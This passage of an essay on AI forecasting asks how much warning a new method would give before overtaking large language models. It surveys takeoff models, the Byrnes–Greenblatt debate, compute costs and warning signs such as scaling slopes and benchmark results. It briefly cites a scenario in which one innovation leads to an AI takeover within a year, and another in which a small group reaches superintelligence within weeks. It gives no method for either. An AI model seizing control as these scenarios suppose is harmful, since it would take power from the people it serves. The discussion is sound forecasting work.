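$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta + 1}$$

Here *θ* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra research effort helps, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement makes the next one come sooner and growth accelerates, while a smaller *λ* means growth slows down. The estimated ratio of *λ* to *β* is 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimate for four other kinds of software is above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model leaves out experiments, which need compute as well as ideas, so it probably overestimates how fast growth would be.

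Christiano's view allows for similar acceleration. In the debate he imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again after six months and again after three. If the first doubling took a year and the pattern continued, all the later ones would fit into the following year. On his argument, people will therefore see weaker versions of a powerful AI first, but the interval between versions could become very short. Shah and colleagues answer that AI would also have to do much of the safety research, so that more work could get done in each month of warning.

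### A forecast of two years from invention to crossover

In *A Bear Case*, a forecast from March 2025, the AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis argued that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI. He expected AGI to come from a new line of research and thought disaster could follow in under a year. Thomas Kwa of METR replied in the comments that this combined two separate questions: whether new technologies often come from a different line of development than the ones they replace, and whether performance jumps when they do.

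Ruthenis had pointed out that nobody invented the car by breeding better horses, the refrigerator by improving cold cellars or the spacecraft by adjusting aeroplanes. Kwa agreed that these inventions did not develop out of the older technologies, but thought that only rockets had produced a jump in performance. He argued that the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses, and that early refrigerators contaminated the ice with ammonia and competed with natural ice shipped from Maine. These were rough comparisons, not measurements, but Ruthenis found the pattern interesting. He suggested that new methods start out very bad, and that people tinker with them until they are marginally better than the old ones and become commercially viable.

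That is the adoption premise, put forward by someone who expects a new paradigm to bring disaster. It is too strong as a general rule, because more than half of the technologies in Sood and Tellis's sample were already ahead when they first went on sale, so their makers had either waited or reached the market late. Products can also improve smoothly while the prototypes behind them improve in leaps, because sellers hold back anything that isn't yet competitive.

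In Ruthenis's scenario, AI makes little progress for eight years, and then a single innovation leads to an AI takeover within a year. Kwa estimated that this would require progress to become about eight times as fast. By Kwa's reading of the data on language models, the move from LSTMs to transformers less than doubled the rate of progress. The growth in time horizons since that exchange already makes eight years of little progress look unlikely.

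In his alternative scenario, an innovation appears in 2027, overtakes transformers in 2029 and makes progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast from then on. He considered this more likely if powerful AI arrives around 2033 and needs a big innovation. In another comment he gave a 50% chance that the next big design change would alter only the slope of progress, and added that any jump might be small.

By the warning formula, this forecast requires the challenger to start only one to two years behind. If it improves 1.5 to 2 times as fast as transformers throughout, it gains between six months and a year of transformer progress each year, and it has two years to draw level. Time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, so a challenger that far behind would have a horizon 10 to 100 times shorter than the leading model's. When the leading model could do a 40-hour task, the challenger could already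 do one that takes between 24 minutes and four hours.

A method that performs that well when first introduced is probably closely related to the transformer, and Kwa wrote that it would have only a "moderately different lineage". A method that started five years behind would have to improve three and a half times as fast as transformers to catch up by 2029. It might improve that fast while developers were rapidly increasing its budget, then slow down after catching up.

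Ruthenis replied that his original claim was about designs and that he did not want to discuss performance. They had largely agreed that a new design can arrive abruptly without a matching jump in performance. That allows for a smooth crossover, but it gives no reason to expect two years of warning if the new design differs more from current ones.

### When the challenger has had little money

The argument from investment is weakest for a small line of research that suddenly attracts a large budget. Suppose a developer has been giving a new method 0.01 per cent of its compute and raises that to 10 per cent after an encouraging result. The method's compute grows a thousandfold, which would take about five years at the usual fourfold growth a year. Even if performance rises smoothly with compute, one training run could produce about five years' worth of progress.

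A careful developer would increase the budget in steps. Three tenfold steps give a thousandfold increase, and the developer would see test results before deciding whether to take each one. Its staff would then have some warning, possibly only a few months, but outsiders would have none unless the developer published the results. Small trials can also mislead, as a comparison of tiny LSTMs and transformers could have.

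Some improvements cost very little. Shah and colleagues worry that someone outside a company could discover a cheap technique that greatly improves models already on sale. Users would suddenly have access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety. Unlike a rival method that must first catch up, the technique would start from the level of the best existing model.

### When AI systems do much of the research

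Automated research could leave fewer methods neglected. A company with thousands of AI researchers could try ideas that human researchers had no time for, including old ones that once needed too much computation. This might reveal a promising competing method while it was still weak. But copies of one model may overlook the same ideas and favour the same ones, which would make streams of work more correlated and overall progress less smooth.

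Bottlenecks also become less protective as AI takes over more of the work. If AI makes nine steps of the ten-step job instantaneous, the job becomes ten times as fast, and the last step, which still needs a person, takes up all the remaining time. Once AI can do that step as well, the limit disappears. Christiano expects people to be adding only modestly to the output by then, so removing them would change little. Yudkowsky disagreed, and compared the change to the removal of horses from transport. Who is right depends on whether AI has been getting faster at the last step for some time or suddenly becomes able to do it.

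The number of developers able to do such work may also be small. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) argues that AI does contribute to its own improvement but that this will not lead to a fast takeoff. It also describes the industry as consolidating around two or three laboratories with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. These laboratories could employ enough human and AI researchers to keep progress smooth internally, but outsiders would see only the results they released.

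## The argument that a new paradigm would give almost no warning

Heavy investment makes progress gradual only if it funds the method that eventually succeeds, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that it won't. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that a small group working on an obscure method could go from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two years, and possibly within a week. He defines superintelligence as AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

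### The case and its numbers

Byrnes believes that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He thinks another learning method can, because human brains already run something like it. It would need little computation, so a small team could afford it. And because it would not start by imitating human text, most of the work would go into making it useful at all, and making a useful version superintelligent would take very little more.

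He presents his numbers as guesses:

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Wait until the new method arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Compute to train it from scratch | About a thousandth of GPT-4's |
| Length of one training run | A couple of weeks |
| Research from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time that research takes | 0 to 2 years |

The upper end of Byrnes's range, thirty person-years, is one year's work for thirty people. The lower end, zero, means that a single training run starts out looking irrelevant and ends in superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, AI systems do millions of person-years of research to make the same progress. Byrnes's estimate doesn't require AI systems to improve themselves, which he thinks would shorten the interval further.

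A warning of zero to two years is not unusual for AI. Across the six changes of method since 2010, the median warning was two months on a strict reading and about two years on a generous one. Byrnes's forecast is unusual in how far performance would rise in that time. AlphaFold made the largest jump of the six, but only in predicting protein structures, whereas Byrnes expects one method to go from niche uses to outperforming people at almost everything.

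The estimate also depends on the starting point. Byrnes counts from when the method first does something impressive that LLMs cannot do, or when many people come to see it as a route to general intelligence. Until then he expects it to resemble today's probabilistic programming, a branch of AI with a few benchmark wins, a few niche uses and some enthusiasts. Anyone who took the method seriously at that stage would have more than two years of warning. Byrnes is already preparing by studying how brains learn, but like Szilard before 1939, he has no working example to show anyone.

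### Whether a better method is waiting to be found

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He regards it as roughly one learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units that start out untrained. The instructions for building it fit into the fairly small human genome. This one design has hardly changed since people lived on the African savannah, yet it has produced farming, science and computers. Nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories, and Byrnes describes the simulations based on them as toys.

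One commenter on the essay doubted that such a secret remains to be found in the cortex, and cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning researchers have already worked out much of what the cortex does. The commenter added that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a limit and that most gains come from scale. But developers train all these designs in much the same way on much the same text, so any shared limit may come from the training rather than from learning in general.

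One objection is that somebody would probably have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the potential profits are very large, but his counterexamples include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which had long carried a $1 million prize. He argues that it might have stayed unsolved even if companies had spent billions on it, and that the eventual proof might still be elegant.

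### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changed

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's LLM, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean, a proof-checking language, endorsed it the next day.

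The hypothesis is still a good example of a truth that people failed to prove for 167 years, but not of a problem that might stay unsolved despite billions of dollars of spending, because a company that had spent billions on AI helped to solve it. The proof is also inelegant. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. Somebody may find a shorter one. Byrnes has lost an example, but the proof does not affect his main evidence for a better method, which is the brain.

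The proof matters more for Byrnes's claim that LLMs will fall short. He wrote that imitating text gives them powerful abilities quickly, but with a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. No earlier text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that an OpenAI model had already settled a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. LLMs can therefore go beyond what people know, at least in mathematics. Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof, however. He says he guided it from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on.

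Byrnes had already softened his position in an interview in February 2026. He no longer said that LLMs would plateau, since they might keep improving as chess engines do, but he still thought they would never match a brain in some respects. He accepted that he would probably have been surprised by how much they could do. He attributed their success at coding partly to the huge number of similar examples in their training data, and partly to the billions of dollars a year he believed companies spend on specialised data and practice tasks.

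To test for the remaining gap, Byrnes imagines millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. People in that position invented language, science and the modern economy. He thinks LLMs would fail because they cannot keep building new concepts on other new ones. They can hold some new ideas in their working text, but most of their knowledge is in the network's adjustable numbers. If they retrained themselves on their own conclusions, he expects they would lock in their mistakes and gradually get worse.

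A proof of 17 million lines suggests that an LLM can build a great deal on its own earlier results. But a proof checker rejects every false step, and Byrnes points out that people invented mathematics without one. Nobody can run the sealed-box test, but his essay has a more practical one: whether an AI can found a company and grow its revenue to $1 billion a year with no human help. The Riemann proof is little evidence of whether an AI could do that.

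In February he thought LLMs were much better at imitating what people do in minutes, or perhaps hours, than what they do in days, weeks or months. By November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. His first premise is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, though nothing has refuted it. If it is wrong and LLMs reach superintelligence first, how much warning a later method would give matters much less.

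The Riemann hypothesis also shows how little warning there can be before a single result. In August 2026, Claude proved a result about a related problem, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the hypothesis itself. The hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Three months later, Alpöge announced the proof of the hypothesis.

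### How much computation it would need

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could also train it from scratch. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips, which would cut training to a couple of weeks. He bases this guess on his views about what the brain computes, and does not defend it in the essay. He does point out that LSTMs and transformers turn compute into performance at different rates, so the scaling curves for LLMs need not apply to a very different method.

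Another comment under the essay estimates the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025 and may cost $30,000 by 2030. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth of that is 15 times less than the commenter's figure and would have cost about $13,000. At these prices, tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to try, which would be a problem for any rule aimed at giant data centres.

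A sceptic asked why a lifetime should be the yardstick, when evolution used far more computation to design the brain. The first commenter agreed that evolution's computation deserves some weight, but less, because evolution is very inefficient. A lifetime's computation is a guess at how much training would need once somebody knows the method, while evolution's is closer to how much it would take to find the method.

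### Why becoming useful might be most of the work

An LLM trained on text where one phrase follows another learns to produce the second phrase after the first. People learn differently. In a hypothetical example from Byrnes, Alice hears something she doesn't understand and asks what it means instead of repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will even invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

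An AI that learned in this way would not gain abilities by imitating human text. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which started with random moves and learned by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. He argues that reaching the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, but going far beyond that took very little more. In his view, anything that could stop his imagined AI short of superintelligence would already have stopped it from using language or doing useful intellectual work.

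Once an AI built on the new paradigm reached human level, its developers could enlarge it, speed it up, copy it and let the copies pool what they had learned. Byrnes pictures the result as a million fast, cooperating versions of the mathematician John von Neumann. They could master an unfamiliar subject in about a day, though they would not know everything at the start.

If he is right, the method faces a threshold effect, as aeroplanes did on the Atlantic route. A method that cannot yet handle language cannot compete with LLMs at most paid work, even if it is improving quickly.

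The longest reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher (identified in Byrnes, 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). Greenblatt pointed out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimated that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one in Go takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. Developers would have to wait two and a half to four years for that increase if their compute grew fourfold a year, but hardly at all if they could move the program to a larger cluster.

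Greenblatt also cited a training run that better supports Byrnes's argument. Between its 15th and 40th hours, a version of AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program that learned only from self-play, improved from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt warned that curves from a single run can exaggerate the speed of progress. Even so, a finished method passed through the top of the human range in about a day, while the field as a whole had taken years. Byrnes's timetable therefore depends on the method being nearly finished when it first looks impressive. Chess suggests that the method may not be, since AlphaZero overtook the leading engine 27 months after the early neural engine Giraffe appeared, slightly longer than the two years Byrnes allows.

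### Whether the new method could be combined with LLMs

Greenblatt also objected that developers would not wait for a finished method. They could combine an early version with LLMs, or train it to imitate human text as well, raising performance in stages. Brains may do little such imitation, but they might do better if they could absorb as much text as an LLM.

Byrnes replied that imitation would get in the way, because Alice would understand less if she automatically copied what other people said. He said that predicting what they would say is different, and useful. He expects any mixture that relies on imitation to perform no better than an LLM, and says that developers already use the brain's other helpful tricks, such as reinforcement learning. In the 2026 interview he compared LLMs to aeroplanes and the next method to a rocket. A heat tile is essential to some rockets but does nothing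 for an aeroplane, so people who judge research by whether it improves LLMs will dismiss the parts of the next method.

The history of AI supports Greenblatt on this point, since developers in translation, protein prediction and chess all first used neural networks alongside older methods. But these hybrids did not always give much advance warning. Few people who saw attention improve recurrent networks concluded that it could replace them.

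Byrnes compared LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt replied that, on this analogy, LLMs would first take over a substantial share of human work. The new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of compute. That would still be fast, but a small group would not be surprising an unprepared world.

### The demand for a bottleneck

People who accept Christiano's argument would say that larger size, higher speed and easy copying will make up for the new method's weaknesses long before it reaches human level. Byrnes answers that something must then be holding the method back, and asks his critics to name it. He cannot think of a bottleneck that would let the method do impressive things yet keep it short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of research.

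One commenter suggested that the brain's method might consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. Because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, a system with only some of the innovations should already partly work. Such an AI might be extremely expensive to run, or no more capable than an unskilled worker, and finding the remaining innovations could take years.

Byrnes accepted that early versions would work badly, but said they would not impress anyone until nearly all the essential parts were in place. Another commenter compared this to copying a modern steam engine one piece at a time. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but the copy may do nothing until the last piece goes in. Byrnes also expects the last pieces to come quickly, because he thinks that once researchers understand the brain in outline, they can look up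 the details in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

Greenblatt named efficiency as the bottleneck. He thinks the first version able to match top experts might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that closing this gap would take a while. He expects somebody to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

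The strength of this answer depends on the cost of each attempt. A thousand times Byrnes's figure is about the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022, which would cost roughly $13 million at the 2025 prices above. A thousand times the lifetime estimate would cost about $200 million. A large company could pay for a few such runs, but not for hundreds of experiments to find out what is wrong. At Byrnes's original figure, a run would cost $13,000, and even a small team could afford hundreds. The length of the warning therefore depends heavily on the cost of an attempt, which nobody knows.

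Greenblatt also denied that a simple method must be quick to develop. He wrote that the core of an LLM could be explained in 30 pages, yet it took many years of research to get from there to today's models. Byrnes responded in February 2026 by estimating what that research had achieved. He estimates that better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data.

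His check on this is nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code better fitted to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

Excluding the savings from hardware and data, seven years of refinement produced about a 12-fold gain. Byrnes takes this as modest support for his view that researchers soon get close to the best a method can do. Better data would matter little to a method that doesn't depend on data the way LLMs do, and cheap training runs would make experiments faster.

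He admits that he is not an expert on training LLMs and that one case is weak evidence. His count leaves out human feedback and reasoning training because he cannot express their benefits as savings in compute. Those steps did much to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant and programmer, and a new method might need several years of similar work. Byrnes remained confident, and in July 2026 he updated his original essay with a link to this analysis.

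The two sides differ less about timing than about what people will see beforehand. One critic expects the transition to take between six months and a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of a decade. The short end of that estimate falls within Byrnes's range. Critics expect people to see increasingly capable and widely used versions first, while Byrnes thinks developers may not release the new AI, or even use it much themselves, before it becomes superintelligent.

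### How soon a new paradigm could arrive

A short warning does not mean that the event is near. Byrnes's range is 5 to 25 years, or from about 2030 to 2050. To support the early end, he notes that LLMs went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though developers had to build huge data centres and train a large workforce along the way. To support the late end, he points to how far researchers still are from understanding the brain.

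Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026 that advanced AI need not be far off even if LLMs cannot reach general intelligence. He used Lindy's Law. The transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance within another nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the rule gives an even chance within 16 years and a 25 per cent chance within about five. He noted that many people who expect LLMs to succeed on their own give similar dates.

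Alexander is right that "it needs a new paradigm" does not imply "it is decades away". But the same formula gives a 25 per cent chance that nothing as important as the transformer will appear for 27 years. The formula estimates when an advance of a given size will arrive, and that advance may not supply what LLMs lack, so the chance of getting the missing method within three years is below 25 per cent unless research has sped up enough to compensate. Alexander expects advances to come sooner than Lindy's Law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and he thinks it will grow even faster once AI systems can contribute.

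Commenters on Byrnes's essay had a similar argument. One pointed out that neuroscientists have worked on the brain for a long time without finding its central method, and saw no reason to expect its discovery in the next five or ten years if LLMs stalled. Another replied that researchers had only recently become able to afford many experiments with a human lifetime's worth of computation. That commenter put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at around 20 per cent even if LLM progress fizzled out.

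Alexander and Byrnes disagree about what a new paradigm would do. Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander predicts that companies will not risk one while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out ideas they already have. Progress would then resume from where LLMs stopped, at about the same rate, so the method would change without a jump. But he also expects companies to suddenly give a neglected method as much compute as they now give LLMs, which is one way to produce a jump. His main reason for expecting the old rate to continue is that past paradigms took over where earlier ones ran out.

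### Whether AI systems would find it first

Many people who expect gradual progress think LLMs will discover their own successor. Byrnes disagreed in 2025. He expected LLMs to help researchers as search engines and programming libraries do, without becoming researchers themselves. He added that he didn't much mind if he was wrong, because his concern was what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

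That comparison now looks too modest. METR concluded that AI's help with research probably explains most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress, and Claude supplied a crucial idea for the Riemann proof. Neither case shows that an LLM can invent a new kind of learning. Most research at AI companies aims to improve LLMs, and the search for the proof had a clear target and a checker that could confirm success.

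Two of Byrnes's premises have opposite implications for how quickly AI researchers would find a new paradigm. If a full training run costs $13,000, a company could have AI researchers test a thousand designs for $13 million, and they should find a good one sooner than people would. But if a design shows nothing impressive until it is almost complete, the AI researchers will learn very little from those tests. A search that selects for higher benchmark scores would keep finding small improvements to LLMs and would discard most parts of a different method. To avoid this, an AI would have to work out most of the design from theory, perhaps from the neuroscience literature.

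If AI systems did manage to find a new paradigm, the wait for it and the warning before it took over would probably both shrink. Ten thousand AI researchers, each working at human speed, could do 30 person-years of work in about a day. Training runs would then limit the speed of progress. At two weeks each, five in a row would take ten weeks.

The discovery would also probably happen inside a large AI company, since few others can run so many AI researchers at once. That contradicts Byrnes's picture of a small group with few resources, but not his prediction of a sudden change. A company that already owned huge data centres could run a promising design on thousands of chips the same day, so hardware would not delay even the inefficient first version that Greenblatt expects.

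## Signs that a challenger is approaching and who can see them

Somebody has to notice a new method before it overtakes LLMs, whether it comes from a small group or from thousands of AI researchers inside one company. Four signs could help, though all of them also give false alarms:

| Sign | What to measure | Seen before an earlier AI crossover? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster improvement per unit of compute | Compute needed for the same error, at several budgets | Translation and transformers, but measured only afterwards |
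| Success where the incumbent stalls | Scores on hidden tasks where the best systems have stopped improving | Yes, in image recognition and chess |
| End of a known obstacle | Progress towards a minimum stated in advance | Yes, in image recognition |
| Movement of researchers and money | Shares of people, papers and funding | Mostly afterwards |

### Faster improvement per unit of compute

To check whether a challenger improves faster with compute than the incumbent, researchers train both methods at several budgets, each with its own best settings, and compare how much compute they need to reach the same error. The challenger has a steeper slope if this ratio keeps moving in its favour as budgets grow, as it did for transformers against LSTMs, whereas a constant ratio means it only reduces the compute needed by a fixed factor.

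Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, applied this test to networks that gain extra layers partway through training. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match them at a budget of 10²⁰ operations, and 1.8 times as much at a budget 12 times larger. It is projected to need 2.7 times as much at 10²⁵ operations, about half of what GPT-4 took. The slope is steeper, but the method is not a new paradigm, since the growing network is still a transformer that learns to predict text.

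Poorly chosen settings can hide a slope or create a false one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) tested ten optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's numbers during training. The fastest, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as the usual choice in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Yet Chen and colleagues cite later work in which Muon saves about 40 per cent at every scale once researchers adjust its settings correctly for model size.

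The best available figure for false alarms comes from *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They retrained 19 modified transformers at 1.2 billion parameters under identical conditions. Earlier papers had claimed a gain for almost all of these changes. Six beat the standard design by more than the usual variation between runs, but only two still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. One of those two failed to train at 3 billion parameters, which leaves one success in 19. Some of the others might have succeeded if each had been tuned separately, and the success rate could be different for true rivals to the transformer.

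Zhao and colleagues also found that a model's error in predicting text can be a poor guide to its ability. One change raised the error by only 2.4 per cent but cut the average score on 12 practical tests by 16 percentage points.

In translation, the steeper slope of neural systems was plain once somebody measured it. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained neural and phrase-based systems on growing amounts of English and Spanish text. With 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU against the phrase-based system's 16.4, and its output had nothing to do with the input. It matched the phrase-based system at about 15 million words, and with all 386 million it led by 31.1 to 28.4. But this comparison appeared in June 2017, about a year after neural systems had taken the lead in human judgements of quality. Gundlach and colleagues measured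 the transformer's steeper slope eight years after the transformer was invented.

### Success where the incumbent stalls

Tasks that the best LLMs fail are an obvious place to look for a rival. In June 2025 the Singapore laboratory Sapient announced that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a brain-inspired network with only 27 million parameters, had scored 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles designed to be hard for deep learning. Social media posts about it drew more than four million views.

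ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested HRM and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 per cent on hidden puzzles and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the testers replaced the brain-inspired network with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score was within about five points of HRM's. Much of the performance came from letting the program revise its answer repeatedly and from training it on the worked examples in the same puzzles it had to solve. HRM could not attempt a puzzle it had not trained on.

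HRM's network was a false alarm, but its training approach had some merit. ARC Prize reports that a successor with about 7 million parameters scored roughly 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

The incumbent may also end the stall itself, as LLMs did on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games without instructions. Chollet (2026), which introduced the test, reports that people could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. Later that year another LLM, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so the earlier scores did not mark a limit of LLMs.

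Still, this sign has the best record of the four. Deep networks won small image contests while the older methods were levelling off. AlphaGo succeeded at Go, where hand-written evaluation had failed, 21 months before AlphaZero beat a leading chess engine. In both cases, the challenger succeeded at one task before it succeeded at another that the incumbent did well.

### The end of a known obstacle

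If people know what is keeping a challenger from being used, they can state the minimum it has to reach and track its progress toward it. Aircraft needed enough range to cross the Atlantic, and deep networks needed cheap computation, which graphics chips supplied. In Koehn and Knowles's experiments, neural translation needed at least about 15 million words of training text. A team that tested it on a tenth as much text would have had good reason to give up.

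Removing an obstacle to a challenger can be a false alarm if another obstacle remains or if the removal also helps the incumbent. In ARC Prize's standard test, GPT-6 Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and with it Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. At the low-effort setting, the score rose from 17.5 to 98 per cent and the cost fell by almost half. The LLM's apparent weakness was largely due to its limited memory between moves, which OpenAI's set-up fixed without a new paradigm.

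### Movement of researchers and money

Investors have put large sums into world models, AI systems that learn to predict how a scene or environment will change. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion in February 2026. Yann LeCun's Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI) raised $1.03 billion a few weeks later, according to *TECH-EXTRA* in the newsletter siliconsandstudio. AMI had twelve employees at the time, Newport (2026) reports in the podcast episode *AI Reality Check*. Luma raised $900 million, General Intuition $320 million and Runway $315 million, according to another newsletter, The Deep View. Olson (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Claude?* that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent each released a world model within the same two weeks in April.

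Some researchers are also moving from LLMs to world models. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, interviewed Louis Castricato, who had worked on LLMs for more than seven years when he gave up his studies at Brown University to found a world-model company. Castricato thought fundamental research on LLMs was over.

The five funding rounds total about $3.6 billion, while O'Brien puts investors' commitments to the leading LLM developers in the trillions. The smaller figure is hard to interpret because "world model" can mean a video generator, a game or the planning part of a robot. LeCun himself has called the term a buzzword.

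In AI, money and people have tended to follow results. Most image researchers switched to deep networks after AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and most language researchers switched to transformers after they had been shown to work. Governments funded long-range missiles 11 years before one worked, but building a missile takes a whole industry. If a few people with a few chips can build the next AI method, funding will probably arrive only after the method works. A surge of interest can also be a false alarm, as it was with capsule networks in 2017.

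### The challengers of 2026

No method that its developers have described publicly is close to overtaking LLMs across the board. Text diffusion is the easiest to compare with them. An ordinary LLM writes one token at a time, from left to right, while a text diffusion model starts with blanks and fills in many of them at once. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to find how much more training compute diffusion needs for the same error:

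| Text diffusion model | Compute needed, relative to an LLM |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, older scoring | 17.8 times |
| Whole text at once, exact scoring | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

The top two rows describe the same models. The older scoring tested them on filling blanks in random order, which they never do in practice. Anyone who relied on it therefore underrated the challenger. The other rows also use a network with separate parts for reading and writing. Much of the remaining improvement comes from making the challenger more like the incumbent, since a model that used one-token blocks would write exactly as an LLM does.

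At the usual fourfold growth in compute each year, being 3 to 12.8 times behind means a lag of about 10 to 22 months. But the lag is hardly shrinking. The whole-text version has a slightly steeper fitted slope, and the two curves, if extended, meet at about 10³⁷ operations. Reaching that from GPT-4's compute would take almost 19 years of fourfold growth. If the true difference in slope were half as large, the curves would meet at 10⁷³ operations, far more than anyone could perform. Wang and colleagues checked two block versions at a budget three times larger than any used for the fit, and both were still as far behind as predicted.

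*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives a more hopeful reading. It studies a variant that replaces words with random ones instead of blanks, and argues that this variant could improve faster with scale than LLMs do. Wang and colleagues cite a later study in which the variant needed 23 times an LLM's compute. Both could be right, because a method can start further behind and still improve faster with scale.

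Diffusion may already lead on other measures. Wang and colleagues report that open diffusion models produce text about 2.5 times as fast as LLMs of similar accuracy, and that commercial developers report speeds up to ten times as fast. They also cite experiments in which diffusion models eventually overtook LLMs when both were trained repeatedly on the same limited text. A shortage of new text could therefore matter more to diffusion's prospects than its slope. Whole-text diffusion is arguably a new paradigm, since it generates text in its own way and has its own limits, while the block version is closer to a modified LLM.

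Continual learning would let a network keep learning after its initial training, whereas an LLM's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) introduces NESTOR, a design for this purpose. A comparable transformer needed 1.13 to 1.29 times as much compute in initial training to match NESTOR, with no trend across four model sizes. This fixed saving does not measure how well NESTOR learns afterwards. If developers can add continual learning to existing LLMs, it will resemble reasoning training, which improved the incumbent without having to catch up with it.

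LeCun's version of a world model would count as a new paradigm. In Newport's description, separate modules perceive a situation, predict what follows, propose actions and judge them. Developers would train each module in its own way, and train a separate system for each field of work. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun calls LLMs a dead end, but Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that research from his own circle found current world models still brittle. siliconsandstudio adds that every model released so far drifts away from the world it represents almost as soon as it starts running. Outsiders could therefore track progress on this obstacle by measuring how long a simulation stays accurate. They can't yet compare a world model with an LLM of similar cost, because neither AMI nor World Labs sells a mature product.

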